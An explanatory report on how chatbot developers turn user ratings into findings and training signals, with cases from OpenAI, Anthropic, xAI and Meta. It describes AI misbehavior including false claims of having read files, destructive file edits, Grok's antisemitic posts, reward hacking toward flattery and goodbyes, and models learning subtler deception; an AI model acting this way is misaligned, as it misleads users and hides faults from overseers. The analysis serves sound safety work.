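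Developers could make some of these cases easier to report by having their agents identify themselves. If every form an agent submitted included the developer's name, a reference number and an address for complaints, a police department or a county office could report a problem the same day, and the developer could use the number to find the session. Some websites would use the label to block agents, which is their right but would make agents less useful. The label would not help the partner, who would have to see the conversation before reporting it.

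## How many reports become a finding

Even when a user notices misbehavior and reports it, the developer has to find that report among all the others and work out what went wrong. The first step is triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and subject to decide who looks at them. A developer can count reports by model version and category, group similar comments, have a model read the flagged conversations, and pass the worrying ones to a person. Someone then has to reproduce the fault.

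OpenAI has described most of these steps, and Anthropic and xAI have described how they tracked down particular faults. But the accounts cover different products and kinds of complaint, and none describes the whole path from an ordinary thumbs-down in a chat app to a finding.

### Ten ratings among 50,000

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and in 1 in 10,000 of them it claims to have read a file that it never opened. That makes 1,000 false claims a day. One user in five notices, which leaves 200 people, and one in twenty of those gives a thumbs-down. The developer therefore receives 10 ratings about the fault. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

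The developer also receives 50,000 thumbs-downs on an ordinary day. If users rate independently, the daily count will typically vary by about 224, the square root of its average, so a count of 50,010 would not stand out.

Waiting helps very slowly, because random variation accumulates along with the extra ratings. The extra ratings would take about five and a half years to reach twice the random variation in the total. Real counts vary more than this, because weekends, news stories and new features change who uses the product and what they use it for.

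Suppose the feedback menu has an option for "Said it did something it had not done" that normally gets two reports a day. That daily count typically varies by only about 1.4 by chance. If all ten users choose the option on the same day, the count rises to 12, and chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 2,000 years.

Some of the ten will probably choose a different option. If only five choose the right one, the count is 7, which would happen by chance about once every seven months. That is still worth investigating, but a company that tracked 200 categories of this size would see a count that high by chance almost every day. Specific categories make rare faults easier to see, but each added category also increases the number of false alarms.

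Counting by model version works best when reports are also counted by category. Suppose the ten ratings all came from a new version that only 1 percent of users had. Those users would normally give 500 thumbs-downs a day, with a variation of about 22, so ten more would still be too few to notice. But they would normally choose the specific category only once every 50 days, so ten in one day would be obvious.

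OpenAI found a strange fault in ChatGPT by breaking down a count in this way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking the model's responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent.

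That did not seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. The company then traced the habit to a reward signal for that personality, which tended to give higher scores to responses that mentioned creatures. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

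OpenAI learned roughly where to look from the complaints and then only had to count uses of the word "goblin". Deception is harder to count because no single word identifies it. A search for "I have read all six documents" would also find chatbots that had actually read them.

### Reading the conversations

A person can read 12 reports in a morning, but not 50,000. Clustering software can make large numbers of reports more manageable by grouping comments with similar meanings. It could group "Never opened my file" with "made up what's in the PDF" even if the users chose different categories, which would recover some misfiled reports.

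*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models don't need a rating to start from. They judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause the change, then cluster the results to find common themes.

Some of the cases are what a safety team would want to see. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to do work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT, without suggesting a backup, wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and told ChatGPT that it had deleted all their data. A reader who saw only the code would have struggled to recognize the problem.

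People often complain to the chatbot itself, so this method can find misbehavior that users never report to the company. Conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. This helps in deciding which conversations to read first, but it doesn't show what share of all violations the method finds. Sheahan reports that the models found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. However, the search still began with users becoming unhappy, so it will tend to miss flattery that users enjoy.

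The most detailed account of what people do with reports concerns OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that users had complained for weeks that the agent was getting worse, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. The team redesigned the /feedback command to offer four options ("bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other") and a text field, and linked each report to the hardware that had produced the response.

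Engineers were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day. A separate group spent a week thinking of possible explanations and testing them one at a time. They found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug also made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

Users had also reported that when Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. If something interrupted the agent between those two steps, the file could be lost. This is closer to misbehavior than a slow server is. None of the four options describes it, so the engineers must have learned about it from the comments or the sessions. The team planned to train the behavior out of future models and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime.

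That week was unusual, and the product's users are mostly programmers, who tend to write good bug reports. The case shows that the process can work, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles a thumbs-down from someone asking ChatGPT about their medication.

### What a model reader can miss

If models read most of the reports, they need to recognize the faults that users point out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that models often miss these faults.

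The researchers took 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, along with good answers from an OpenAI model. They had another model write four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential step. That model also wrote complaints about the 2,000 flawed answers, like those a hurried user might type, at three levels of detail.

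Two other models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the flawed answers, with and without a complaint. The table gives the share of errors each one fixed.

| What the model received | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong", or something similar | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

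(The researchers tested the two middle rows on a smaller sample. For the smaller model, the text of the paper gives somewhat lower figures than its tables do.)

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a bare thumbs-down. It helped the larger model by only about three percentage points, compared with about nine for a full explanation. In a more detailed breakdown, telling the larger model only that it was wrong made it slightly worse at correcting reversed causes and effects.

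Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 complaints that real people had typed to chatbots. The larger model resolved 89 percent of these cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it. The smaller model resolved 53 percent with it and 26 percent without it.

They also asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better of the two revised answers. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault, the judge should always have chosen that revision. For the larger model, it did so in 55 percent of these cases with planted errors and 34 percent of those from real conversations. For the smaller model, the figures were 81 and 54 percent.

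When an original answer and its flawed version differed only in the planted error, the judge preferred the original at least 96 percent of the time, so it could usually detect the errors. It was less reliable when the uncorrected answer had also become better organized or more polished. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes of this kind, and the judge seems to have rewarded them.

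A developer might ask a model to pick out the genuine complaints before a person sees any. The model could then discard the complaints the developer most needs, which are about errors the model does not recognize on its own. A safer design would show the model the user's comment and ask whether that complaint is correct, rather than whether the response is good.

The evidence from real conversations is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors. A model decided whether a revision had fixed the fault by checking whether it addressed the user's complaint, which could itself be mistaken. The researchers measured the model's agreement with human annotators on a sample of these decisions using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The 34 percent figure therefore depends on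 decisions that people often disagreed with.

The study also tested typed comments rather than buttons, and its invented complaints were always correct. The title's claim that models "can not detect" this information is too strong, since the larger model fixed 86 percent of the planted errors without any complaint. But a developer's tests would probably catch those errors anyway, so the developer needs user reports for the remaining 14 percent.

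### Mistaken and malicious ratings

Users can also be wrong, and some lie. The best public data on this comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Within days, Meta AI's blog post *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic. Meta later released many of the conversations.

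Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed a larger set, from the launch to mid-November 2022. About 31 percent of users had given any feedback. The researchers had three paid crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority view.

| User's reaction to the message | Number of messages | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
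|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with almost half the messages that users had called inappropriate. Some of those users may still have been right, because someone who has just mentioned a miscarriage may reasonably object to a cheerful remark that a stranger would consider harmless.

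The result also depends on how researchers count disagreement. An earlier paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), found that crowdworkers agreed with 79 percent of users' dislikes, but it counted a message as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers disliked it.

Even so, the flags were useful. Crowdworkers were about three times as likely to judge a message bad when a user had flagged it as inappropriate as when it had received no feedback.

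The bigger problem was that users left most inappropriate messages unflagged. Crowdworkers considered about 1.1 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, which would be roughly 30,000 across the whole set. Users applied that label to 2,272 messages, and the crowdworkers rated only about 1,230 of those as bad for any reason. Users therefore correctly labeled at most about 4 percent of the inappropriate messages. This is a rough estimate from a sample, but it suggests that the invented example, in which users rate 1 percent of false claims, is not absurdly pessimistic, especially since rudeness is much easier to notice than a false claim about a file.

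Meta's researchers also studied how to deal with trolls, who deliberately give false feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a program to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. The program's error rate was 4 percent when all the users were honest and 31 percent when half were trolls who mislabeled 80 percent of their messages.

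The most successful remedy in this test was to judge each user by their whole record. The researchers trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. They discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then any remaining labels that disagreed. This reduced the error rate to 12 percent. Checking each label without considering who had supplied it reduced the rate only to 19 percent.

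The method failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly offensive messages and mark them all as safe. The program's error rate was then 28 percent, higher than the 21 percent it had with no filter. The benefit with real users was small. When Xu and colleagues removed unreliable raters from the BlenderBot data, the accuracy of a model trained on the rest rose from 80.7 to 82.0 percent.

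A filter like this could also remove some of the best reports of misbehavior. It measures a user's reliability by their agreement with a model, so an accountant who regularly catches errors that the model can't recognize would look like a troll. The developer could keep flagged users' ratings out of training and still have someone read a sample of their reports.

### Making the fault happen again

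To turn a group of complaints into a finding, the developer usually has to reproduce the fault and identify its cause. Anthropic has published two accounts of how difficult this can be, even when many people complain.

Three technical faults affected Claude in August and September 2025. One, which began on August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Complaints that month looked at first like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

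On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Negative reports rose sharply on the day of the change, but the company didn't immediately connect the increase to the change.

The reports were also contradictory. A user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next request sent there too, so some people had a terrible experience while others saw nothing unusual. Two other faults were causing different symptoms at the same time. If Anthropic had been able to sort complaints by server, as OpenAI's Codex team did that autumn, the pattern might have been obvious. Its engineers also had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

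User reports did help once the engineers knew what to look for. After they removed one of the faults from Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, they noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fit the same cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12, the day the engineers fixed the fault there. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution. A developer can take this kind of precaution without waiting for proof when the change is easy to undo.

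Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes for a new series of complaints. On March 4, the company reduced the amount of reasoning its coding agent did by default, because some users had long delays. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the agent forgetful. On April 16, it told the agent to write shorter messages, which made its code worse. The company had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

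The forgetfulness bug affected sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the record of its old reasoning once, to save money and time, but it kept deleting the record at every later turn. It kept editing files with less and less information about why it had made its earlier changes, and users reported repetition and odd choices.

Anthropic had reviewed and tested the change before releasing it. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other hid the bug in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write shorter messages had also passed weeks of internal testing, but the company ran a broader set of tests in response to the complaints, and one of them showed a 3 percent drop.

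Anthropic said it was eventually able to identify and fix the problems because people used the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and that several said they had canceled their subscriptions. Their anger is understandable, but the company's delay doesn't necessarily imply bad faith. An engineer who can't reproduce a fault, and whose own copy of the software works, has some reason to suspect ordinary variation.

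These faults affected paying programmers who noticed quickly and complained loudly. The false claims in the invented example would get ten thumbs-downs a day but probably wouldn't lead anyone to cancel a subscription.

### When the complaints are public

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok received. The company noticed the posts the next morning and disabled Grok on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

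To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. It concluded that three instructions were responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, the company then deleted the added instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the posts, to check that the problem was gone.

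Public complaints have advantages here. An engineer could see Grok's reply, the request and the earlier posts in the thread without asking anyone's permission. People who hadn't prompted Grok could also object. Engadget describes trolls who criticized the repair and called for the offensive version to return. In private chats, they would have been the only people rating its replies, and they would presumably have given them a thumbs-up.

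It's less clear how much the complaints contributed to the speed. Grok's fault was blatant and began within hours of a single update, and engineers can delete written instructions one line at a time, whereas Anthropic's faults were intermittent and overlapped. xAI calls feedback from X users "a significant help to monitoring", but doesn't say whether users or its own staff noticed the posts first. It said it disabled Grok because of an increase in "abusive usage".

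Outsiders could also read the offensive posts, but they could not check xAI's account of the cause as directly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out that the company had published its system prompts but little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Its experiments are good evidence that the three instructions triggered the posts, but they don't explain why a model told to match the tone of a conversation would go as far as praising Hitler. To find that out, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to other models and compare the replies.

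## How ratings are turned into training signals

xAI's engineers repaired Grok by finding the instructions that had triggered the offensive posts. A developer can also train a reward model on users' ratings and use it to change the chatbot, without finding the cause of anything.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes in detail how the company trained models on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis people gave to messages from its Meta AI chatbot.

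### From taps to a dataset

The developer first chooses what to count. A Meta AI user can hold a finger on a message and pick a heart. To compare hearts with thumbs, Meta checked which new users were still active in their second week. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they stayed were 8 percent higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 percent lower odds. Meta chose hearts partly for this reason. (This is only a correlation. People who already enjoy chatbots may give hearts and come back whatever the responses are like.)

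The developer then labels the data. Each of Meta's examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label of 1 if the response had received a heart or 0 if it hadn't. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive a heart, so a random sample of a million would include about 1,000. Meta built a set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts, to give the reward model enough of them to learn from. This inflates the reward model's predicted probabilities, but it shouldn't much affect which of two responses scores higher.

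The zeros are a bigger problem, because a 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the response. A correct explanation of a tax form and an invented one both get a 0 if nobody presses the heart, and almost nobody does. Meta's researchers noticed that hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. A reward model trained on these labels therefore learns more about when people give hearts than about which responses are good.

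If a developer leaves out unrated messages and compares thumbs-ups with thumbs-downs, the ratings can still favor a false claim that most users don't notice. In the earlier example, the AI falsely told 1,000 people a day that it had read a file. Of these, 200 noticed and 10 gave a thumbs-down. If 2 percent of the other 800 gave a thumbs-up, the dataset would contain 16 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs for the same false claim, and the reward model would learn to predict that users mostly like it.

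### Predicting the rating

A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model. Meta took a version of its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and replaced the part that produces text with one that produces a score. It then trained the model to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy. For a single example, this is:

loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

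Here s is the label, 1 if the user gave the rating and 0 if not. The reward model's prediction is p, the probability that the user gives the rating, and log is the natural logarithm. The reward model calculates p from a raw score u, which depends on the conversation so far (x) and the response (y):

p = σ(u(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 3 becomes about 0.95.

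Because s is always 1 or 0, only one of the two terms in the loss formula applies to each example. If the reward model predicts a heart with a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the user gave one and 2.30, about twenty times as large, when the user didn't. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

Meta tested its reward model on 5,000 later conversations. The model scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85 percent of the time. It was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten versions that Meta had already tested on users, the average predicted score correlated with the actual change in hearts at 0.95.

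These results show that the model could predict hearts, but it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. It also sometimes penalized valid refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Meta tried to filter such cases out of the data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so it left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

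### Ratings and pairwise preferences

Developers more often train reward models on pairwise preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same conversation and chooses the better one, and the reward model learns to give that one a higher score. The usual loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, and x and σ mean the same as before. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other response, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

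When a reward model is trained on comparisons between two responses, only the difference between their scores matters, so anything the responses share cancels out. A user's good mood, for example, benefits both equally. Ratings of single responses don't have this advantage, because each rated response comes from a different conversation. The reward model has to learn from the data whether people gave a thumbs-up for the last response, for an earlier one, or because they had just had good news.

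Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single rated responses instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of annotators' choices, randomly removed one response from each pair, and labeled the remaining one as good or bad. A model trained this way was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the dataset grew.

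This is somewhat reassuring, but the labels still came from annotators who had seen both responses. The test measured what a developer loses by splitting the pairs, but left out the moods, farewells and unnoticed errors that affect real users' ratings.

Pairwise preferences are also limited because, as Frik and colleagues point out, a binary vote doesn't reveal which aspects of a response influenced the rater. Like a user, an annotator may choose an answer because it sounds more confident.

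### Combining the rewards

Developers usually add the predicted rating to other rewards. With just two, the weighted sum becomes:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary + w × user

The primary score might come from annotators' judgments of accuracy and helpfulness, the user score is the predicted rating, and w is the weight on the user score.

Suppose a man asks whether his business plan is ready to show to a bank. A candid answer points out that the plan leaves out his largest cost, and a flattering one calls the plan excellent. Using invented numbers, suppose the candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and −0.2 on the user reward (raw scores can be negative), while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. The candid answer then scores 0.4 higher on the primary reward, and the flattering one scores 1.2 higher on the user reward.

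| Weight on user score (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The candid answer's overall lead is 0.4 × (1 − w) − 1.2 × w, or 0.4 − 1.6w. The lead is zero when w is 0.25. Above that weight, training favors flattery, even when the primary reward has 70 percent of the total weight.

Even a small weight can have a large influence if the scores are far apart. If the flattering answer led by 2.4 on the user score instead of 1.2, it would win at any weight above about 0.14. The weight at which the flattering answer wins varies by prompt, and for a question about the boiling point of water, it might never win. Increasing w therefore changes the chatbot's answers to more and more prompts, rather than switching them all from candid to flattering at once.

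Adding a new reward can also weaken the old ones, as happened with the ratings in OpenAI's April 2025 update, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

The last step is reinforcement learning. In Meta's experiment, the chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original version. After about 10,000 rounds, Meta had a new model. One run took one to two days on 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

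### What Meta got for its hearts

Meta trained three versions of a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Unlike in the formula above, each reward scored its own set of prompts, and the weights don't add up to 1. Meta then ran an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

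| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | None | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by a large percentage, but from a very low base. Users gave hearts to about 1,000 baseline responses per million prompts, compared with 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The researchers calculated that the moderate version's true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because they treated every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. The aggressive version's 28 percent gain is probably too large to be chance.

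Han and colleagues are too generous when they write in their introduction that Meta achieved this "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The aggressive version's helpfulness score was 16 percent lower than the baseline's. Safety fell less, with a little over one extra violation per hundred test prompts, and it didn't get worse when Meta tripled the weight on hearts.

Most visibly, responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

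The aggressive version also began overusing phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

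Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a higher score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. The goodbyes were fairly harmless and easy to find by counting the word "bye", but flattery would be much harder to count. Meta's researchers acknowledged that reading examples and measuring positive sentiment could miss subtler changes, a problem made worse because users, rather than the researchers, had defined the reward.

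They sensibly suggested counting the predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. This would probably stop the chatbot from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. It would be less effective against comforting falsehoods that annotators also find helpful.

Training a model on ratings can produce harmful behavior, as it did in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing*. The study simulated thousands of conversations, labeled the most successful ones thumbs-up and the least successful thumbs-down, and trained a model on those labels. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would happen with real people.

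### Four reasons not to train directly on ratings

Another group at Meta later decided against using predicted ratings in this way. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was engagement, measured by how many people chatted with the characters and how much they chatted. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses.

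The group also trained models to predict what users would do after a response, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart or a thumbs-up, or write a comment. The models for continued conversations and thumbs-ups did fairly well. In a small study, their rankings of chatbot versions mostly matched those from the main reward.

Even so, the researchers concluded that these models were "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning because four biases make reward hacking easy.

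Users often rate a final answer but not the clarifying question that came before it. A reward model trained on these ratings then gives low scores to questions and high scores to long answers. This would be particularly harmful in a coding agent, which might delete the wrong folder because it didn't ask which one the user meant.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues connect this pattern to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, and it is also very similar to what happened with the hearts.

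A third bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings quite accurately by recognizing the activity, without learning to judge the response. Similarly, Nie and colleagues found that their reward models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response.

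Biases from the activity and the mood should do less harm when the system compares several responses to the same message, because they share the same context. But a reward model that has mostly learned to recognize the context will choose poorly between those responses.

Meta used the ratings in rejection sampling, a method of choosing examples for the chatbot to imitate. A model writes several responses to each of many real prompts, and reward models score them. The best response to each prompt goes into the training set if its score is high enough, and the developer then trains the chatbot on that set. Meta ranked the responses using predicted ratings as well as the main reward.

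Rejection sampling is a safer use of the ratings because they can only help choose among responses that a model has already written. If the model writes eight answers to the man with the business plan, the most flattering one may not be much worse than its usual answers. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses and pushing their scores up, so it has many more chances to find the reward model's weaknesses. Rejection sampling doesn't remove the bias, though. Meta rebuilt the training set for each new version, and a slight preference for flattery could accumulate over several versions.

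Meta's paid annotators were not a perfect alternative because they, like other people, often disagree about which of two chatty responses is more engaging. The researchers had three annotators judge each of a set of pairs. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised one reward model's accuracy from 67 to about 71 percent. Against a single annotator's choices, which included many disagreements, its accuracy stayed around 59 or 60 percent.

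### The failure of version 12

Version 12 of Meta's character model is easy to mistake for a case of thumbs-ups ruining a chatbot. The evidence doesn't support that.

Before releasing a version, the team calculated its win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred its responses to those of the previous version. Successful versions usually had a win rate of 50 to 65 percent. Version 12 reached 70.7 percent on prompts from real users, which looked like a big improvement, but only 43.7 percent on prompts from Meta's internal testing, where the reward model preferred the old version more often.

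In the A/B test, the number of people who chatted barely changed, and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9 percent. The previous version had increased that amount by 18.2 percent.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. The reward model had learned from a particular collection of user conversations, and its scores were reliable only for responses similar to the ones in it. Training pushed the chatbot toward responses that scored very high but were too unusual for the scores to be reliable. This can happen with any learned reward, including one based on annotators' comparisons, which was the main reward in this project. The researchers cite version 12 as one reason for keeping predicted ratings out of direct reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that thumbs-ups caused the failure.

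Emojis had also become much more common, and the team later reduced them. They probably don't explain the failure on their own, since the successful version 11 had a similar increase.

Meta responded by treating an unusually high win rate as a warning. It now aims for about 60 percent, tries to stay below 65, and watches for large differences between results on internal and user conversations. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again.

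These are good precautions against overfitting, but they might not catch sycophancy. Meta knew that version 12 had failed because people used it less. If a version flattered people and they chatted more as a result, it would pass the same A/B test. This could realistically happen, since Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

### Feedback in the conversation itself

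Because few people press the buttons, developers have looked for feedback in what users type next. A request such as "label the y-axis" implies that the chatbot's first chart was missing something. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this kind of feedback in two large public collections of conversations. It made up more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations, and most of it was negative.

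Praise turned out to be a questionable training signal, because a developer that rewarded every praised response would reward some of the chatbot's worst ones. The user messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of these conversations, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for complying with inappropriate requests. In one of the two collections, many of the praised responses came from conversations in which users tried to get past the model's safety rules and encouraged it as they went.

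Complaints were less suspect as a training signal. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so users were mostly objecting to bad answers. This is consistent with Meta's finding about hearts, since people can withhold a heart from a refusal without complaining about it.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce more responses like those users had praised and fewer like those they had complained about. On WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral's score, which started at −19.0, barely changed with one collection but rose to 11.7 with the other.

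The researchers also tried to use the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each disappointing answer based on the user's complaint, then trained the small models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, without the complaint.

Reading the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and hurt in all four on WildBench. In the worst case, it lowered the score from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that the WildBench questions were already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it less likely to follow clear instructions.

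Don-Yehiya and colleagues disagree that feedback like this is too noisy to be useful. They blame the evaluation, arguing that AI judges often fail to recognize the corrections that feedback makes possible. This is a serious objection, since Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score both benchmarks. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested feedback only as a way to revise individual answers. They expect the same to be true of training but don't demonstrate it. Repeating the training experiment with expert human judges could help settle the disagreement, though it wouldn't solve the problem of users who praise a chatbot for breaking its rules.

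Researchers have also shown that hostile users can alter a model through their ratings, as *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports.

### Training in place of an investigation

Training on thumbs-downs is tempting because it is quick. One of Meta's runs took a day or two, while Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find a single bug in Claude Code. Training also works before anyone at the company understands a complaint, because the reward model can learn to give low scores to what users dislike.

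A developer who trains on ratings may reduce complaints without ever looking for the cause of the misbehavior. Suppose training reduces the thumbs-downs from people whose chatbot falsely claimed to have read their files. The chatbot may have learned to open the files, or it may have learned to write "Based on your documents" instead of "I have read all six documents", which is just as misleading but harder to catch. The reward model can't distinguish between these changes because it is given only the conversation and the rating.

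The second outcome is worse than doing nothing, because the false claims continue and the developer no longer receives the complaints that might have revealed them.

According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward signal by having its Codex agent compare training responses that mentioned the creatures with ones that didn't. OpenAI then removed that signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. If it had simply trained on users' complaints instead of investigating, it might have ended up with one reward discouraging goblins and another still encouraging them.

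A chatbot may also pick up an unwanted habit from its training conversations rather than from the reward. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emojis by removing them from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating emojis in the earlier parts of the conversations it trained on, so the team had to clean up those conversations as well.

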